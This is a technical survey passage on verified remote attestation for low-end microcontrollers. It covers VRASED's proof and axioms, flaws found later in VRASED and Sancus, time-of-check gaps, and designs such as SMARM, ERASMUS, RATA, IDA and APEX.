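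The device is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning. The last condition in the definition is M ≠ AR(t), where t is the time of the run that produced the tag σ. But t is undefined if the attacker made up σ without running the routine. The sensible reading is that the attacker wins if the routine never measured M with this challenge.

In the electricity meter example, malware wins if the meter returns a valid tag for the utility's program while the attested region contains something else. If the malware restores the original program just before the measurement, the region does hold M, so the answer is correct under the definition and the malware doesn't win, even if it returns a moment later.

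VRASED's definitions leave out guaranteed execution, which was one of SMART's goals. In *Obtaining Provably Secure Services from Formally Verified Remote Attestation*, Tsudik, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2019) outline extensions to VRASED for proving that a device has run a given program, installed an update, restarted or erased its memory.

### How the proof fits together

The proof has four parts, and computers checked only some of them.

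*Checking the circuit.* The designers used *model checking*, in which a program examines every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. They described each part of HW-Mod as a state machine and checked it with a model checker called NuSMV. They then combined the parts into one circuit, which resets the chip whenever any part signals a reset. A tool translated the finished circuit from Verilog, a language for describing hardware, into NuSMV's language, so the designers could not accidentally verify something different from what they had built.

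NuSMV checked the combined circuit against all ten rules in 0.28 seconds, using 13.6 MB of memory on a desktop computer. The problem is small because the circuit only compares addresses with fixed bounds and stores very little state. The check covers only HW-Mod, not the processor around it, so the result holds for any program the processor runs, provided the processor's signals are accurate.

F∗ had checked the HMAC function in its own logic, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues rewrote the result by hand as an LTL formula to combine it with the hardware rules. Under this formula, the routine produces HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), M) if it runs to the end without a reset or an interrupt, and if its code, K and the attested region stay the same.

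No tool checked this translation. The formula also describes the whole routine, including the lines that copy K and call HMAC twice, which HACL∗ does not cover. Those lines are short enough to check by reading, but a user still has to trust them.

The designers used Spot, a tool for working with LTL formulas, to check that the rules together imply soundness. The check relies on a simple model of the device in which the contents of ROM never change, memory changes only through a processor write or a DMA access, and the regions CR, KR, XS, MR and AR do not overlap. The attested region therefore can't include the reserved stack, which malware can't write to anyway, or the few bytes of MR.

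The soundness proof has two stages. The first shows that the attested region stays the same throughout the run. The exit rule keeps the processor inside the routine until the end, the write rule stops the routine from writing to the region, and the pause rule stops DMA from doing so. Nothing else can change memory. The second stage adds the interrupt rule and the translated guarantee for HMAC. All the conditions of that guarantee then hold, so the routine must produce the correct tag.

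Spot also checked a secrecy result for K, that other software cannot read K directly or read anything the routine writes outside MR. The proof uses the key, stack and write rules and all three DMA rules.

MR is an exception because other software has to read the tag. The paper deals with MR in a written argument that the entry rule prevents malware from running fragments of the routine, so at the end of a run MR contains only a finished tag, which does not reveal K. The argument does not cover what MR contains if a reset stops the routine partway, which would matter if the HMAC code stored intermediate values there.

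The final step is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could win the attestation game could use the same method to forge HMAC tags. A MAC is unforgeable if an attacker who can get tags for messages of their choice still can't produce a valid tag for a new message. An attacker who won the game would have a valid tag for some M that the routine had never measured with this challenge. That tag would be an HMAC forgery, so nobody can win the game if HMAC is unforgeable.

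De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues give the reduction in a short proof on paper. Their theorem assumes only that HMAC is a secure MAC, but the proof seems to need HMAC to be a *pseudorandom function*, which is a stronger assumption. It means that nobody without the key can tell HMAC's output from random values. The proof treats each one-time key as random because HMAC computed it, but the output of an unforgeable MAC doesn't necessarily look random.

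Cryptographers commonly make this assumption about HMAC, and it has good support. In *Verified correctness and security of OpenSSL HMAC* (2015), Beringer, Petcher and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that HMAC with SHA-256 is a pseudorandom function, provided the function at the core of SHA-256 has certain properties that nobody knows how to prove. They acknowledge critics who think such proofs have little practical value because they do not properly account for work an attacker can do in advance.

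A computer could also check the reduction. *Cerisier* (2026), which presents a logic for proving properties of attestation on processors whose pointers carry access rights, cites a formally verified proof that attackers cannot forge attestations. That proof uses SSProve, a tool for checking cryptographic arguments.

### The seven axioms

The proof relies on seven axioms to apply to a real chip. The first five concern the hardware and the last two the compiler, which turns C into machine code.

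| | Axiom | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | PC always contains the address of the instruction that the processor is executing | Hardware |
| A2 | When the processor accesses memory, Daddr contains the address, and Ren or Wen is on | Hardware |
| A3 | When a DMA controller accesses memory, DMAaddr contains the address and DMAen is on | Hardware |
| A4 | A reset sets all registers to zero before software runs again, and software cannot change how resets work | Hardware |
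| A5 | When an interrupt occurs, irq is on | Hardware |
| A6 | When a function returns, it leaves nothing behind in the registers it used | Compiler |
| A7 | The compiled HMAC code computes the same results as the verified C code | Compiler |

The hardware axioms are necessary because HW-Mod can respond only to its seven inputs. If the processor could read K without putting the address on Daddr, the key rule would hold in every state that NuSMV examined, and malware would still get the key. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state that OpenMSP430, the open-source version of the MSP430 that they modified, satisfies A1 to A5, but they did not verify the processor itself. *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) later reported attacks on VRASED's implementation despite the proof.

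A6 is a strong assumption about the compiler. The designers base it on the convention that a function restores the registers it has used, but most such conventions require a function to restore only some registers and let it leave anything in the rest. A6 requires all registers to be clean when the routine returns, and the proof relies on this to rule out any leak of K through them.

A7 is necessary because the guarantees of HACL∗ cover the C code but not the compiled program. Compilers with a proof of correctness exist, such as CompCert, but none produced code for the MSP430 when the designers built VRASED, so they used the chip's standard compiler and assumed that it worked correctly.

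Beringer and colleagues avoided this gap by working in a single proof assistant, Coq. They proved that the C code for HMAC in a 1999 version of the OpenSSL library follows the published standard, that the machine code CompCert produces from it does too, and that the algorithm in the standard is a pseudorandom function. Coq checked every connection between these results, so nobody had to translate a guarantee by hand. However, their proof does not cover timing, which HACL∗'s secret independence partly covers.

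VRASED's protection against timing attacks also assumes that the compiler and processor introduce no timing leaks into the HMAC code, but the list of axioms omits this. A7 covers only the code's results, which a compiler could preserve while adding a branch that depends on the key. The preprint concludes that the routine has no timing leak because the HACL∗ code has none, and the published version adds the assumption about the compiler and processor. The assumption is plausible for SHA-256, which needs only simple operations such as additions, shifts and bitwise logic. Zinzindohoué and colleagues point out that on some processors even multiplication can take varying time.

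Anyone relying on the proof also has to trust the tools behind it. For HACL∗, these include the F∗ type checker, KreMLin, and Z3, an automatic solver that F∗ uses to complete proofs. Like SMART, VRASED excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

The axioms also help in moving the design to another microcontroller. VRASED's designers suggest writing the new chip's specification as a set of axioms, then adapting the rules and the circuit to match. This should be fairly easy for other simple single-core chips, such as the Atmel AVR. In *PARseL*, De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues take a different approach to attestation and work towards a verified root of trust on top of seL4, a microkernel (a small operating system core) with a proof of correctness.

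### What VRASED costs

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues measured VRASED on a reprogrammable chip, where look-up tables implement the logic and registers store its state. They also considered versions without a reserved stack. In one, the routine erases its memory before returning. In another, it calls HMAC a second time with a constant in place of the key. Because HACL∗ uses the same memory layout for inputs of the same length, the second call overwrites everything the first left behind.

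| | Unmodified chip | Reserved stack | Erasure by the routine | Second HMAC call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | 1,842 | 1,964 | 1,954 | 1,954 |
| Registers | 684 | 721 | 717 | 717 |
| Lines of Verilog | 4,034 | 4,621 | 4,516 | 4,516 |
| ROM for the routine (bytes) | 0 | 4,500 | 4,522 | 4,570 |
| Reserved working memory (bytes) | 0 | 2,332 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to attest 4 KB at 8 MHz | – | 0.45 s | 0.45 s | 0.90 s |

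The standard design, with the reserved stack, adds 122 look-up tables (6.6%) and 37 registers (5.4%), and has 587 lines of Verilog. The preprint's text lists 19 registers and 434 lines, but its table matches the published figures.

These percentages cover only the added logic, not the ROM or the reserved stack. The stack takes 2,332 bytes, equivalent to 57% of the working memory on a model with 4 KB and 14% on a model with 16 KB. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues put it at 3.5% because they measure it against the chip's 64 KB address space, most of which is not working memory.

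The other two versions avoid this drawback, but the chip must then erase its working memory at every boot, as SMART does. HACL∗'s proofs don't cover erasure, so a version that erases its own memory would need a new proof. Having the compiler insert the erasing code would instead mean trusting the compiler more. The second HMAC call relies only on properties that HACL∗ already has, but it doubles the running time.

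### Comparison with SMART and Sancus

In the comparison by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, SMART needs slightly less additional logic than VRASED because it does not protect against DMA. VRASED is faster, probably because of its code rather than its architecture, since both designs compute HMAC in software.

Sancus is faster than either, but it adds roughly 1,460 look-up tables and 810 registers, about 12 and 22 times as many as VRASED. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues attribute the difference in size to Sancus's hardware-only design. They also note that its trusted hardware takes 2.5 times as many lines of Verilog as VRASED's, and that none of Sancus's lines are verified.

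But Sancus does more than attest memory. *Sancus 2.0* describes how several companies can remotely install software on the same device and communicate securely with their own programs, and how those programs can store data safely and interact with others they trust. VRASED provides none of these services by itself. By these figures, VRASED needs much less hardware when a device needs only attestation, but they don't cover a hybrid design with all of Sancus's functions.

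## Flaws found in designs that had been proved secure

Three years after VRASED appeared, Bognar and colleagues found working attacks on it and on a version of Sancus that can handle interrupts. Both designs came with proofs, and every attack in their case study breaks a property that one of the proofs was supposed to guarantee.

### The case study

The Sancus proof concerns *enclaves*, programs whose memory other software on the chip cannot access. A processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so the length of the delay reveals something about what the enclave was doing. Interruptible Sancus adds waiting time to hide this.

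Its designers proved on paper that the ability to interrupt enclaves gives an attacker no new information. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, state the main consequence as a formula. Let T(s) be an enclave that holds a secret s, let A be an attacker who cannot use interrupts, and let A′ be an attacker who can. The symbol ≡ means that the attacker sees no difference. For any two secrets s₀ and s₁,

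A[T(s₀)] ≡ A[T(s₁)] ⇒ A′[T(s₀)] ≡ A′[T(s₁)].

A programmer who has made an enclave safe against A therefore shouldn't have to worry about interrupts. Jo Van Bulck and Frank Piessens, two of the study's three authors, had helped write this proof.

Both designs are open source, so Bognar and colleagues could work on the original code. They wrote each attack as a program and ran it in a cycle-accurate simulation of the modified processor. Automated builds repeat the experiments and publish reference output, which makes the results easy to reproduce. They also published patches, separate from the attack code.

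*Bridging the Gap* counts seven places where the study found that interruptible Sancus differs from its formal model, and adds two more. Van Bulck (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, cites both papers and gives a total of more than 16 mismatches and omissions for Sancus and VRASED together. If that total includes the nine Sancus mismatches, at least eight others concern either VRASED or what the Sancus model left out about the attacker.

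Bognar and colleagues trace the flaws to three causes. A chip can behave differently from the model, a real attacker can have an ability that the model omits, or the reasoning can contain a mistake.

### Abilities missing from the attacker model

The clearest VRASED example of a missing ability is measuring time. An optional part of VRASED checks that an attestation request came from the verifier by comparing the request's tag with the correct one. The study showed that how long this comparison took depended on the correct tag, which is secret. Malware on the device can measure that time with the MSP430's timer, which counts single clock cycles and is open to all software.

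This leak concerns the tag on a request and does not reveal K directly. None of VRASED's ten hardware rules covers it, because they restrict memory access and control flow but not how long the routine takes. The verified HMAC code doesn't prevent it either, because HACL∗'s guarantee of secret independence covers only the library, and the comparison was ordinary code outside it.

The study also introduced a new side channel based on DMA. Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck (2025) explain in *Wait a Cycle* that DMA transfers share the memory bus with the processor, so their timing can reveal when an enclave is using memory, even if the hardware blocks all reads of that memory. VRASED's ban on DMA during attestation should at least limit this channel, but a design that only blocked DMA access to protected addresses would still leak this timing information.

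Formal models often leave side channels to future work. The usual justification for small chips is that they lack caches and other features that attacks on larger processors exploit. Van Dijck and colleagues point out that this simplicity also helps the attacker, because timing measurements have very little noise on a processor with few sources of random delay.

### Chips that differ from the model

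VRASED's developers responded to the timing leak by replacing the comparison function with one that always checks the whole tag. Van Dijck and colleagues found that the replacement also leaks timing information. Its loop always runs the same number of times, but the work in each iteration depends on the data, and in simulation its running time varied between 60 and 138 clock cycles. They concluded that the replacement could even make guessing the tag faster than before.

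The replacement is a small example of an implementation that differs from what its designers intended. Even VRASED's unlisted assumption about timing does not cover this leak, because it concerns only the compiler and processor, and the leak was already in the C code.

Compilers do introduce such leaks. Van Dijck and colleagues compiled a simple test of whether two 64-bit numbers are equal. A recent version of the standard MSP430 compiler produced code that stops at the first difference, while the older compiler supplied with Sancus produced code that always takes the same time. So whether a program leaks can depend on the compiler and version a manufacturer uses. VRASED's axiom A7, which concerns only the code's results, would hold in both cases.

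The Sancus mismatches are better documented. The table lists the seven from 2022, followed by the two from *Bridging the Gap*.

| In the formal model | On the simulated chip |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One instruction takes 7 |
| The first instruction after an interrupt takes its usual time | It takes one cycle longer |
| An interrupted enclave can resume only once | It can resume several times |
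| An interrupt handler cannot restart the enclave it interrupted | It can |
| There is only one enclave | Software can create several |
| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| An enclave cannot change how interrupts behave | It can |
| A forbidden memory access raises an exception, which software can handle | It resets the chip |
| An enclave cannot reset the chip | It can |

Most of these look minor, but the first matters because the designers calculated the padding from the longest instruction, so a single extra cycle makes it wrong.

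In VRASED, such a mismatch would mean that one of the hardware axioms (A1 to A5) is false, and the model checker could not detect this.

### Mistakes in the reasoning

Busi, Degano and colleagues wrote in *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (2024) that nobody had yet found an error in the logic of the Sancus proof. The deductive errors reported in the 2022 study were therefore presumably in VRASED. The reduction in VRASED's published proof contains one error of this type, because it needs a stronger assumption about HMAC than the theorem states, but the error does not lead to an attack.

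*Exceptions Prove the Rule* then reported a more serious error in the Sancus proof, found during an attempt to repair the chip. *Bridging the Gap* had shown that resetting the chip after a forbidden memory access leaks information. The obvious remedy was to raise an exception instead, as the formal model does, but the model was wrong about when exceptions occur. An attacker who combined exceptions with interrupts could distinguish two enclaves that looked identical without interrupts, which the theorem rules out. The attack also worked on the simulated processor.

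The repair slightly changes the model's timing of exceptions, which on the chip corresponds to a fixed delay of six cycles between the start of the offending instruction and the exception handler. In the example that exposed the error, the secret still leaks, but now an attacker without interrupts can see it too. Interrupts therefore give an attacker no advantage, and the theorem is true again. A programmer would be wrong, both before and after the repair, to take "provably secure" to mean that the enclave's secret is safe.

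The model of interruptible Sancus takes about 35 pages to define, and its designers checked the proof by hand. Busi and colleagues recommend machine-checked proofs, which would have helped here. In VRASED, too, a deductive error is most likely in the steps that no tool checked.

### Why patches are not enough

Bognar and colleagues describe their patches as ad hoc. Each one fixes a particular fault in one version of the code. The designers still wrote the model separately from the processor, chose by hand which abilities the attacker has, and did part of the reasoning on paper, so the same process could produce more faults of the same kinds. Both mismatches later reported in *Bridging the Gap* were present in the fully patched version of Sancus, which supports this view.

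RATA, APEX and PURE may also have inherited the flaws, because all three are built on VRASED's code and rely on its security argument as part of their own. RATA deals with software that changes between measurements, APEX proves that a program ran, and PURE proves that a device has installed an update, restarted or erased its memory. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) describes APEX's hardware as a superset of VRASED's, but the added rules cannot make an axiom true if it is false for the processor the designs share.

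Bognar and colleagues tested all but one of their attacks on VRASED itself, so they say only that these designs may be affected. They demonstrated the remaining attack, which targets an extension of VRASED for secure peripherals, in APEX.

The evidence for the faulty comparison function is firmer. Van Dijck and colleagues found it in the code of RATA and of two later designs, TRAIN and ACFA. TRAIN attests networks of devices. ACFA reports the path a program took through its code and uses VRASED to authenticate those reports, as *ACFA* (2023) describes. The harm the function does in each design depends on the application.

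Repeating VRASED's verification in a new design would not catch problems like these. For example, *CASU* (2022), which protects devices by controlling how their software is updated, includes VRASED's properties in its own verification. This confirms that the combined circuit still obeys VRASED's rules, but it doesn't check whether the processor satisfies the axioms.

### What the proofs still rule out

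VRASED's proofs still have value despite the study's findings. NuSMV examined every state of the monitoring circuit, and a false axiom or a mistake in a later step does not affect that result. As long as the processor's signals are accurate, no program outside the routine can read K from its protected memory. Testing could not establish this, because there are too many programs to try. SMART had no comparable result for its access-control circuit.

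Proofs also help to find flaws. VRASED's designers discovered SMART's mistake about interrupts while verifying their own design, and Bognar and colleagues acknowledge that constructing a proof can expose vulnerabilities in time to fix them. A written list of axioms also helps testers, because each axiom is a specific claim about the hardware that they can try to refute. Van Bulck concludes that formal models are valuable when testing guides and refines them.

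### Narrowing the gap

*Bridging the Gap* automates some of that testing. Its tool, ALVIE, feeds sequences of instructions to a simulator generated from the processor's hardware code and builds a state machine from the responses. It does this for two values of the secret, with and without interrupts, then checks whether the formula for interruptible Sancus holds. If the formula doesn't hold, ALVIE produces a program that demonstrates the problem.

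ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches from 2022. It missed the seventh, which involves multiple enclaves, because it could not yet create more than one. It also confirmed that the patches for the six worked and that no later code change had undone them. A full analysis takes an hour to a couple of days on a server, so developers could run it whenever they change the design.

The guarantee is statistical. With the settings Busi and colleagues used, there is at least a 96% chance that the learned models are good enough for the check to be right with a probability of at least 96%. These figures assume that instruction sequences occur as often as they do in ALVIE's random sampling, but an attacker would look for a rare sequence that works. The tool also tests only the attackers and enclaves its user describes, so it can't find attacks that depend on an ability nobody thought to include.

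Designers can also apply formal checks directly to a chip's hardware code. VRASED's designers did this for their monitoring circuit but not for the processor around it. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) reports that such checks found faults in the erasure of secrets and in access to registers. A related analysis, which traces where secret data can flow, found a path that let software read parts of an encryption key. These checks cover every behaviour that the formal model represents, but they can miss flaws in anything the model leaves out.

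Designers could also generate the hardware from a verified description, which would make the two less likely to differ. Busi and colleagues point out that this requires writing the design in a special language from the start, so designers can't use it for existing chips.

*Cerisier* proves properties of complete systems that combine trusted, untrusted and attested programs, and the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. This should prevent deductive errors like the one in the Sancus proof. However, the proofs are about a mathematical model of a processor, loosely based on a real instruction set, so a manufacturer would still have to show that its chip behaves like the model.

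Even if every step of VRASED's proof is correct, the proof applies to a processor only to the extent that the processor satisfies the proof's axioms. This includes the processor that VRASED's designers used.

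## Software that changes between or during measurements

Even on a chip that satisfies every axiom, a valid tag describes the attested region only as it was when the routine read it. Malware can be absent during measurements and active between them. This is the *time-of-check-time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem, and the period that no measurement covers is the time-of-check gap. Malware can also move from one part of memory to another while a measurement is running. A measurement is *temporally consistent* if the attested region stays the same from the first byte read to the last. VRASED ensures this by banning interrupts and DMA, but only while its routine runs.

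### A device measured once an hour

Suppose the utility measures the electricity meter's program every hour, on the hour. The program fills 4 KB, and VRASED takes 0.45 seconds to measure it at 8 MHz.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00.00 | The routine starts, with the program intact |
| 12:00:00.45 | The routine returns a valid tag |
| 12:00:10 | Malware gets in through a security hole and rewrites part of the program |
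| 12:00:10 to 12:59:50 | The meter reports false readings |
| 12:59:50 | The malware restores the original program |
| 13:00:00.00 | The routine starts again |
| 13:00:00.45 | The routine returns another valid tag |

The malware controlled the meter for 59 minutes and 40 seconds, and the utility received two correct answers. The measurements covered only about 1/8,000 of the hour.

Sending requests at unpredictable times would not solve this, because malware can see a request arrive and erase itself before the measurement begins (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020, *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*).

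They also calculate how much processor time it would take to measure often enough that malware could not run undetected between measurements. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles (0.125 seconds) to arrive, do its work and erase itself, the gaps between measurements must be shorter than that. Each measurement takes 3.6 million cycles, so the meter would have to measure itself about 6,300 times an hour, leaving less than 22% of its processor time for metering. Real malware could be faster, for instance if it only had to switch an output on.

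### Letting the device work during a measurement

Uninterrupted measurement is the simplest way to get temporal consistency, but the device can do nothing else during it. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) gives the example of an 8 MHz device that takes 7 seconds to measure 10 KB. That is too long for many safety-critical devices. The device could abort a measurement when something urgent comes up, but malware could then abort every measurement and blame urgent work. The verifier would need other evidence to judge whether each abort was justified.

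SMARM allows interrupts but makes it hard for malware to exploit them. It divides the attested region into n blocks and measures them in a secret random order. Other software can run between blocks, but nothing can interrupt the measurement of a block. The device derives the order from K and the challenge, so the verifier can reconstruct it and check the tag, as Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon explain.

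Malware can count how many blocks the routine has measured, but it can't tell which ones. If it stays where it is, the routine will eventually reach it, so its best strategy is to jump to another block at random after each step. If the malware fits in one of the n blocks, each step has about a 1/n chance of catching it. Its chance of escaping all n steps is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large. Seven complete measurements, each in a new order, reduce that chance to below 0.1%.

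Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested SMARM on a 110 MHz Arm chip with 512 KB of flash memory, alongside a task that had to run 10, 100 or 1,000 times a second. The task ran at close to its normal rate with blocks of up to 1,024 bytes. With 4,096-byte blocks under the operating system FreeRTOS, it ran at 27% of its normal rate at all three speeds.

Blocks lasting only a few milliseconds slowed down even a task that runs ten times a second. This is probably because the operating system keeps time by counting regular interrupts, about one per millisecond, and misses some of them during a long block. The published run times imply that a 1,024-byte block takes about 0.96 milliseconds and a 4,096-byte block about 3.8 milliseconds.

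Smaller blocks therefore suit real-time work, but the device has to store the secret order in protected memory, and the list grows with the number of blocks. Two variants, together called SMARM+, reduce the storage:

- *SMARM+PRNG* keeps one bit per block to mark the blocks already measured, and uses a random number generator to pick from the rest.
- *SMARM+FPE* keeps no list. It encrypts the step number with a cipher whose outputs are also numbers from 0 to n − 1, so every step gives a different block.

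The table shows the cost of one complete measurement.

| | SMARM | SMARM+PRNG | SMARM+FPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected storage, 1,024-byte blocks | 576 bytes | 64 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Time, 1,024-byte blocks | 490 ms | 526 ms | 726 ms |
| Energy, 1,024-byte blocks | 145 mJ | 153 mJ | 221 mJ |
| Protected storage, 64-byte blocks | 13,312 bytes | 1,024 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Time, 64-byte blocks | 644 ms | 9,310 ms | 4,229 ms |

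SMARM+PRNG is slow with small blocks because it searches its list of bits at every step. Seven measurements with plain SMARM and 1,024-byte blocks would take about 3.4 seconds, though other tasks could run throughout.

The security proofs for these designs are pen-and-paper proofs and assume that TrustZone-M isolates the routine correctly. They show that an attacker can't guess the complete order of the blocks. SMARM requires a stronger guarantee, because malware would benefit from guessing just the next block. The same reasoning probably shows that an attacker can't guess the next block either, but the definition of security doesn't require this.

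### Scheduled self-measurement

SMARM cannot detect malware that leaves before the measurement starts. ERASMUS makes this harder by having the device measure itself on a schedule, without waiting for a request. At time t, the device stores the record

M(t) = ⟨t, H(mem), MAC(K, t, H(mem))⟩,

where mem is the content of its memory at that time and H is a hash function. The verifier collects the stored records later. Collection is fast because the device only has to read and send them. On a 1 GHz board it took 0.015 milliseconds, compared with 286 milliseconds when the board also had to measure 10 MB of memory on request.

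Suppose the meter measures itself every hour and the utility collects the last 24 records at midnight. Malware that arrives at 12:10 and leaves by 12:50 escapes detection, but if it stays until 13:05, it shows up in the 13:00 record. A single measurement at midnight would miss it in either case. The records are in ordinary memory, so the malware can delete the 13:00 record, but it can't forge a replacement, and the utility will notice that the record is missing.

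The device also needs a clock that software can't change. Otherwise, malware present during the 13:00 measurement could delete the record of it, set the clock back to 12:55 and leave. Five minutes later, the clean device would measure itself and produce a valid record for 13:00. The malware could then return and correct the clock.

Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals as an improvement, using K to generate the schedule so that malware can't predict it. If measurements were an hour apart on average, malware that arrived at a random time and stayed for ten minutes would have roughly a one-in-six chance of being caught. If the schedule had a minimum interval, malware could lower that chance by arriving just after a measurement.

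ERASMUS needs 13% more registers and 14% more look-up tables than the unmodified MSP430, the same overhead as the version of SMART it builds on. Carpent and colleagues argue informally that ERASMUS is secure, relying on the protections of the underlying design.

### A hardware record of the last change

RATA addresses the time-of-check gap differently, using a small circuit that records when program memory was last written. This record, called LMT (latest modification time), is part of the attested region, so the tag covers it. Software can read LMT, but any attempt to write to it resets the chip.

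One version, RATA-A, uses a clock that software can't change. Two rules, written in the same logic as VRASED's, describe its circuit:

G { Mod(LMT) → reset }

G { Mod(AR) ↔ setLMT }

Mod means that the processor or a DMA controller is writing to the region in brackets, and setLMT is the signal that copies the current time into LMT. In the hourly example, the malware last wrote to memory at 12:59:50, when it restored the original program. The reply at 13:00 therefore contains the time 12:59:50, and the utility knows it authorised no update then.

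RATA-B works without a clock, which many cheap chips lack. It uses the verifier's challenges to mark time:

1. At 12:00 the utility sends challenge C₁. The program is newly installed, so the circuit stores C₁ in LMT. The utility notes the time at which it received a valid reply with this value.
2. If nothing writes to program memory in the next hour, the reply at 13:00 still contains C₁.
3. If something does, the circuit replaces C₁ with the new challenge, C₂, before the routine computes the tag. The utility sees C₂ and knows that the program changed after the 12:00 measurement, though not exactly when.

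This works only if the device checks that each request came from the verifier. Otherwise, malware could submit C₁ again after changing the program, and the circuit would store the value that the utility expects. The timing leak in VRASED's request check, which RATA's code shares, could therefore matter here. Challenges must also never repeat. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues warn that a single bit meaning "changed" would not be enough, even with authenticated requests. For example, malware could block the reply that reports the change and wait for the next request, by which time the bit would be clear.

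RATA needs very little hardware. Compared with VRASED, RATA-A adds 13 look-up tables and 4 registers, while RATA-B adds 57 look-up tables and 27 registers. Neither slows the attestation routine. RATA can save time because a verifier that already knows the program only needs to check that LMT has not changed, and measuring the 32 bytes of LMT is about ten times faster than measuring 4 KB. This suits real-time devices better than SMARM does, since the uninterrupted period is short and malware cannot escape detection by chance. But after any change, the device needs another full measurement.

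The record also helps rule out malware that moves between devices to avoid detection. Suppose three meters give valid replies to requests sent at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02, and their programs last changed at 9:00, 10:30 and 11:15. All three were therefore clean from 11:15 to 12:00, so malware could not have been hiding on one while the utility checked another. If their clean periods did not overlap, the utility could not rule this out.

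In the formal definition of security, the verifier chooses a start time, and the attacker wins if it produces a valid reply even though the region differed from the expected content at any moment since then. A model checker confirmed that both circuits obey their rules, taking less than a second for each. Pen-and-paper proofs show that RATA meets the definition if VRASED is secure.

RATA records changes to program memory only. This is enough to detect new code if the chip can't execute code from data memory, which the design assumes. Both versions of RATA also treat every restart as a change, because someone with physical access could have reprogrammed the chip while it was off. The verifier therefore can't distinguish a harmless power cut from tampering.

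### Monitoring the routine instead of hiding the key

Most hybrid designs ban interrupts partly because an interrupt could expose K while the routine is using it. *IDA* (Arkannezhad, Feng and Sehatbakhsh, 2024) removes K from the routine. The routine computes an ordinary hash of the challenge and the memory, while a hardware module checks that the routine reads every address in order. If it does, the module computes an HMAC of the final hash with a key that never leaves the module.

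In the basic version, any interrupt or DMA write restarts the routine. IDA+ instead continues after an interrupt if the attested memory hasn't changed. The module stores the intermediate hash and the last address read where malware can't alter them, and it allows interrupts only between steps of the hash.

Arkannezhad and colleagues report these results on an MSP430 at 8 MHz:

- The hardware is about 19% larger than the unmodified chip. The HMAC circuit makes up just over half of the added module.
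- Measuring 8 KB takes about 488 milliseconds without interrupts, roughly half as long as with VRASED.
- One attestation added about 12% to the running time of three test programs.
- With an interrupt every 10 milliseconds, IDA kept restarting until it gave up after 20 attempts. IDA+ finished with the same 12% overhead as before.
- Frequent restarts can raise IDA's energy use to 2.5 times that of the other designs, while IDA+ uses about as much as VRASED.

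IDA+ is also meant to close the time-of-check gap, using a single bit that shows whether program memory has changed since the last successful attestation. Arkannezhad and colleagues consider this an advantage over RATA because it needs less storage. But it seems to leave IDA+ open to the attack that RATA-B prevents by authenticating requests. In IDA's threat model, malware can call the attestation routine with its own challenge. It could change the program and then run an attestation that the verifier didn't request, which would clear the bit. The device would then answer the verifier's next request as if the program had not changed. To prevent this, the module would need a way to recognise genuine requests.

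Arkannezhad and colleagues describe their security argument as informal and leave verification to future work. The lack of verification is a significant weakness because their design replaces VRASED's verified restrictions with a more complicated monitor.

### Proofs of execution

A complete history of program memory doesn't show that the program ran, or that a reading came from it. Malware can leave the meter's program untouched and send the utility a false number. SMART tried to solve this by measuring code and then jumping to it. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, argue that this shows only that the code started, because a reset could stop it before it finished, or DMA could change its output.

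Their design reverses the order, so the device runs the code first and measures it afterwards. They originally named it VAPE, but later work, including *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*, calls it APEX. APEX adds to VRASED a one-bit flag, EXEC, which only the hardware can change.

1. The verifier sends a challenge, the boundaries of the code to run (ER) and the boundaries of an area for its output (OR). It can also send the code itself.
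2. Ordinary software on the device stores these values in a reserved area called METADATA and jumps to the first instruction of the code. The hardware sets EXEC to 1.
3. The code runs to its last instruction and writes its result to OR.
4. VRASED's routine computes the tag HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), ER, OR, METADATA). METADATA includes EXEC.
5. The verifier computes the tag that it would expect for this code, this output and EXEC = 1, and compares.

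The hardware clears EXEC if anything interferes before the measurement is complete.

| Event that clears EXEC | What malware could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Something writes to the code | Run different code, then put the expected code in its place |
| Execution enters the code after its first instruction, or leaves before its last | Run only part of the code |
| An interrupt arrives during the run | Change intermediate results, or resume at a different instruction |
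| DMA is active during the run | Change the data that the code is using |
| DMA or other software writes to the output area | Replace the result |
| Something changes the stored boundaries or challenge | Pass off an old run as a response to a new request |
| The chip resets | Claim that an unfinished run was complete |

The rule for interrupts, for example, is G { (PC ∈ ER) ∧ irq → ¬EXEC }. It resembles VRASED's interrupt rule, but an interrupt while the code is running only clears the EXEC flag instead of resetting the chip. The device can keep working, but it has to run the code again from the beginning to get a valid proof.

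De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues demonstrated APEX on a fire sensor that reports to a fire department. With APEX, the department learns that the right program ran from start to finish on that device after the request, and that it produced the temperature reading that came with the proof. Ordinary attestation would show only that the program was in memory. The department can also get proof that the device ran the code that sounds the alarm. It still has to trust the sensor hardware, since holding a flame to the sensor would produce a false reading with a valid proof.

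APEX and VRASED together add 302 look-up tables and 44 registers to the chip. Producing a proof takes up to 0.9 seconds for 8 KB at 8 MHz, plus the code's running time. For many devices, the larger drawback is that nothing can interrupt the code, however long it runs.

The evidence for APEX is similar to that for VRASED. A model checker verified the combined circuit against 20 rules. This took three minutes, compared with less than a second for VRASED alone, because the boundaries of the code and output can vary. Another tool checked that the rules imply that EXEC behaves correctly, and a proof on paper shows that the whole scheme is secure if VRASED is.

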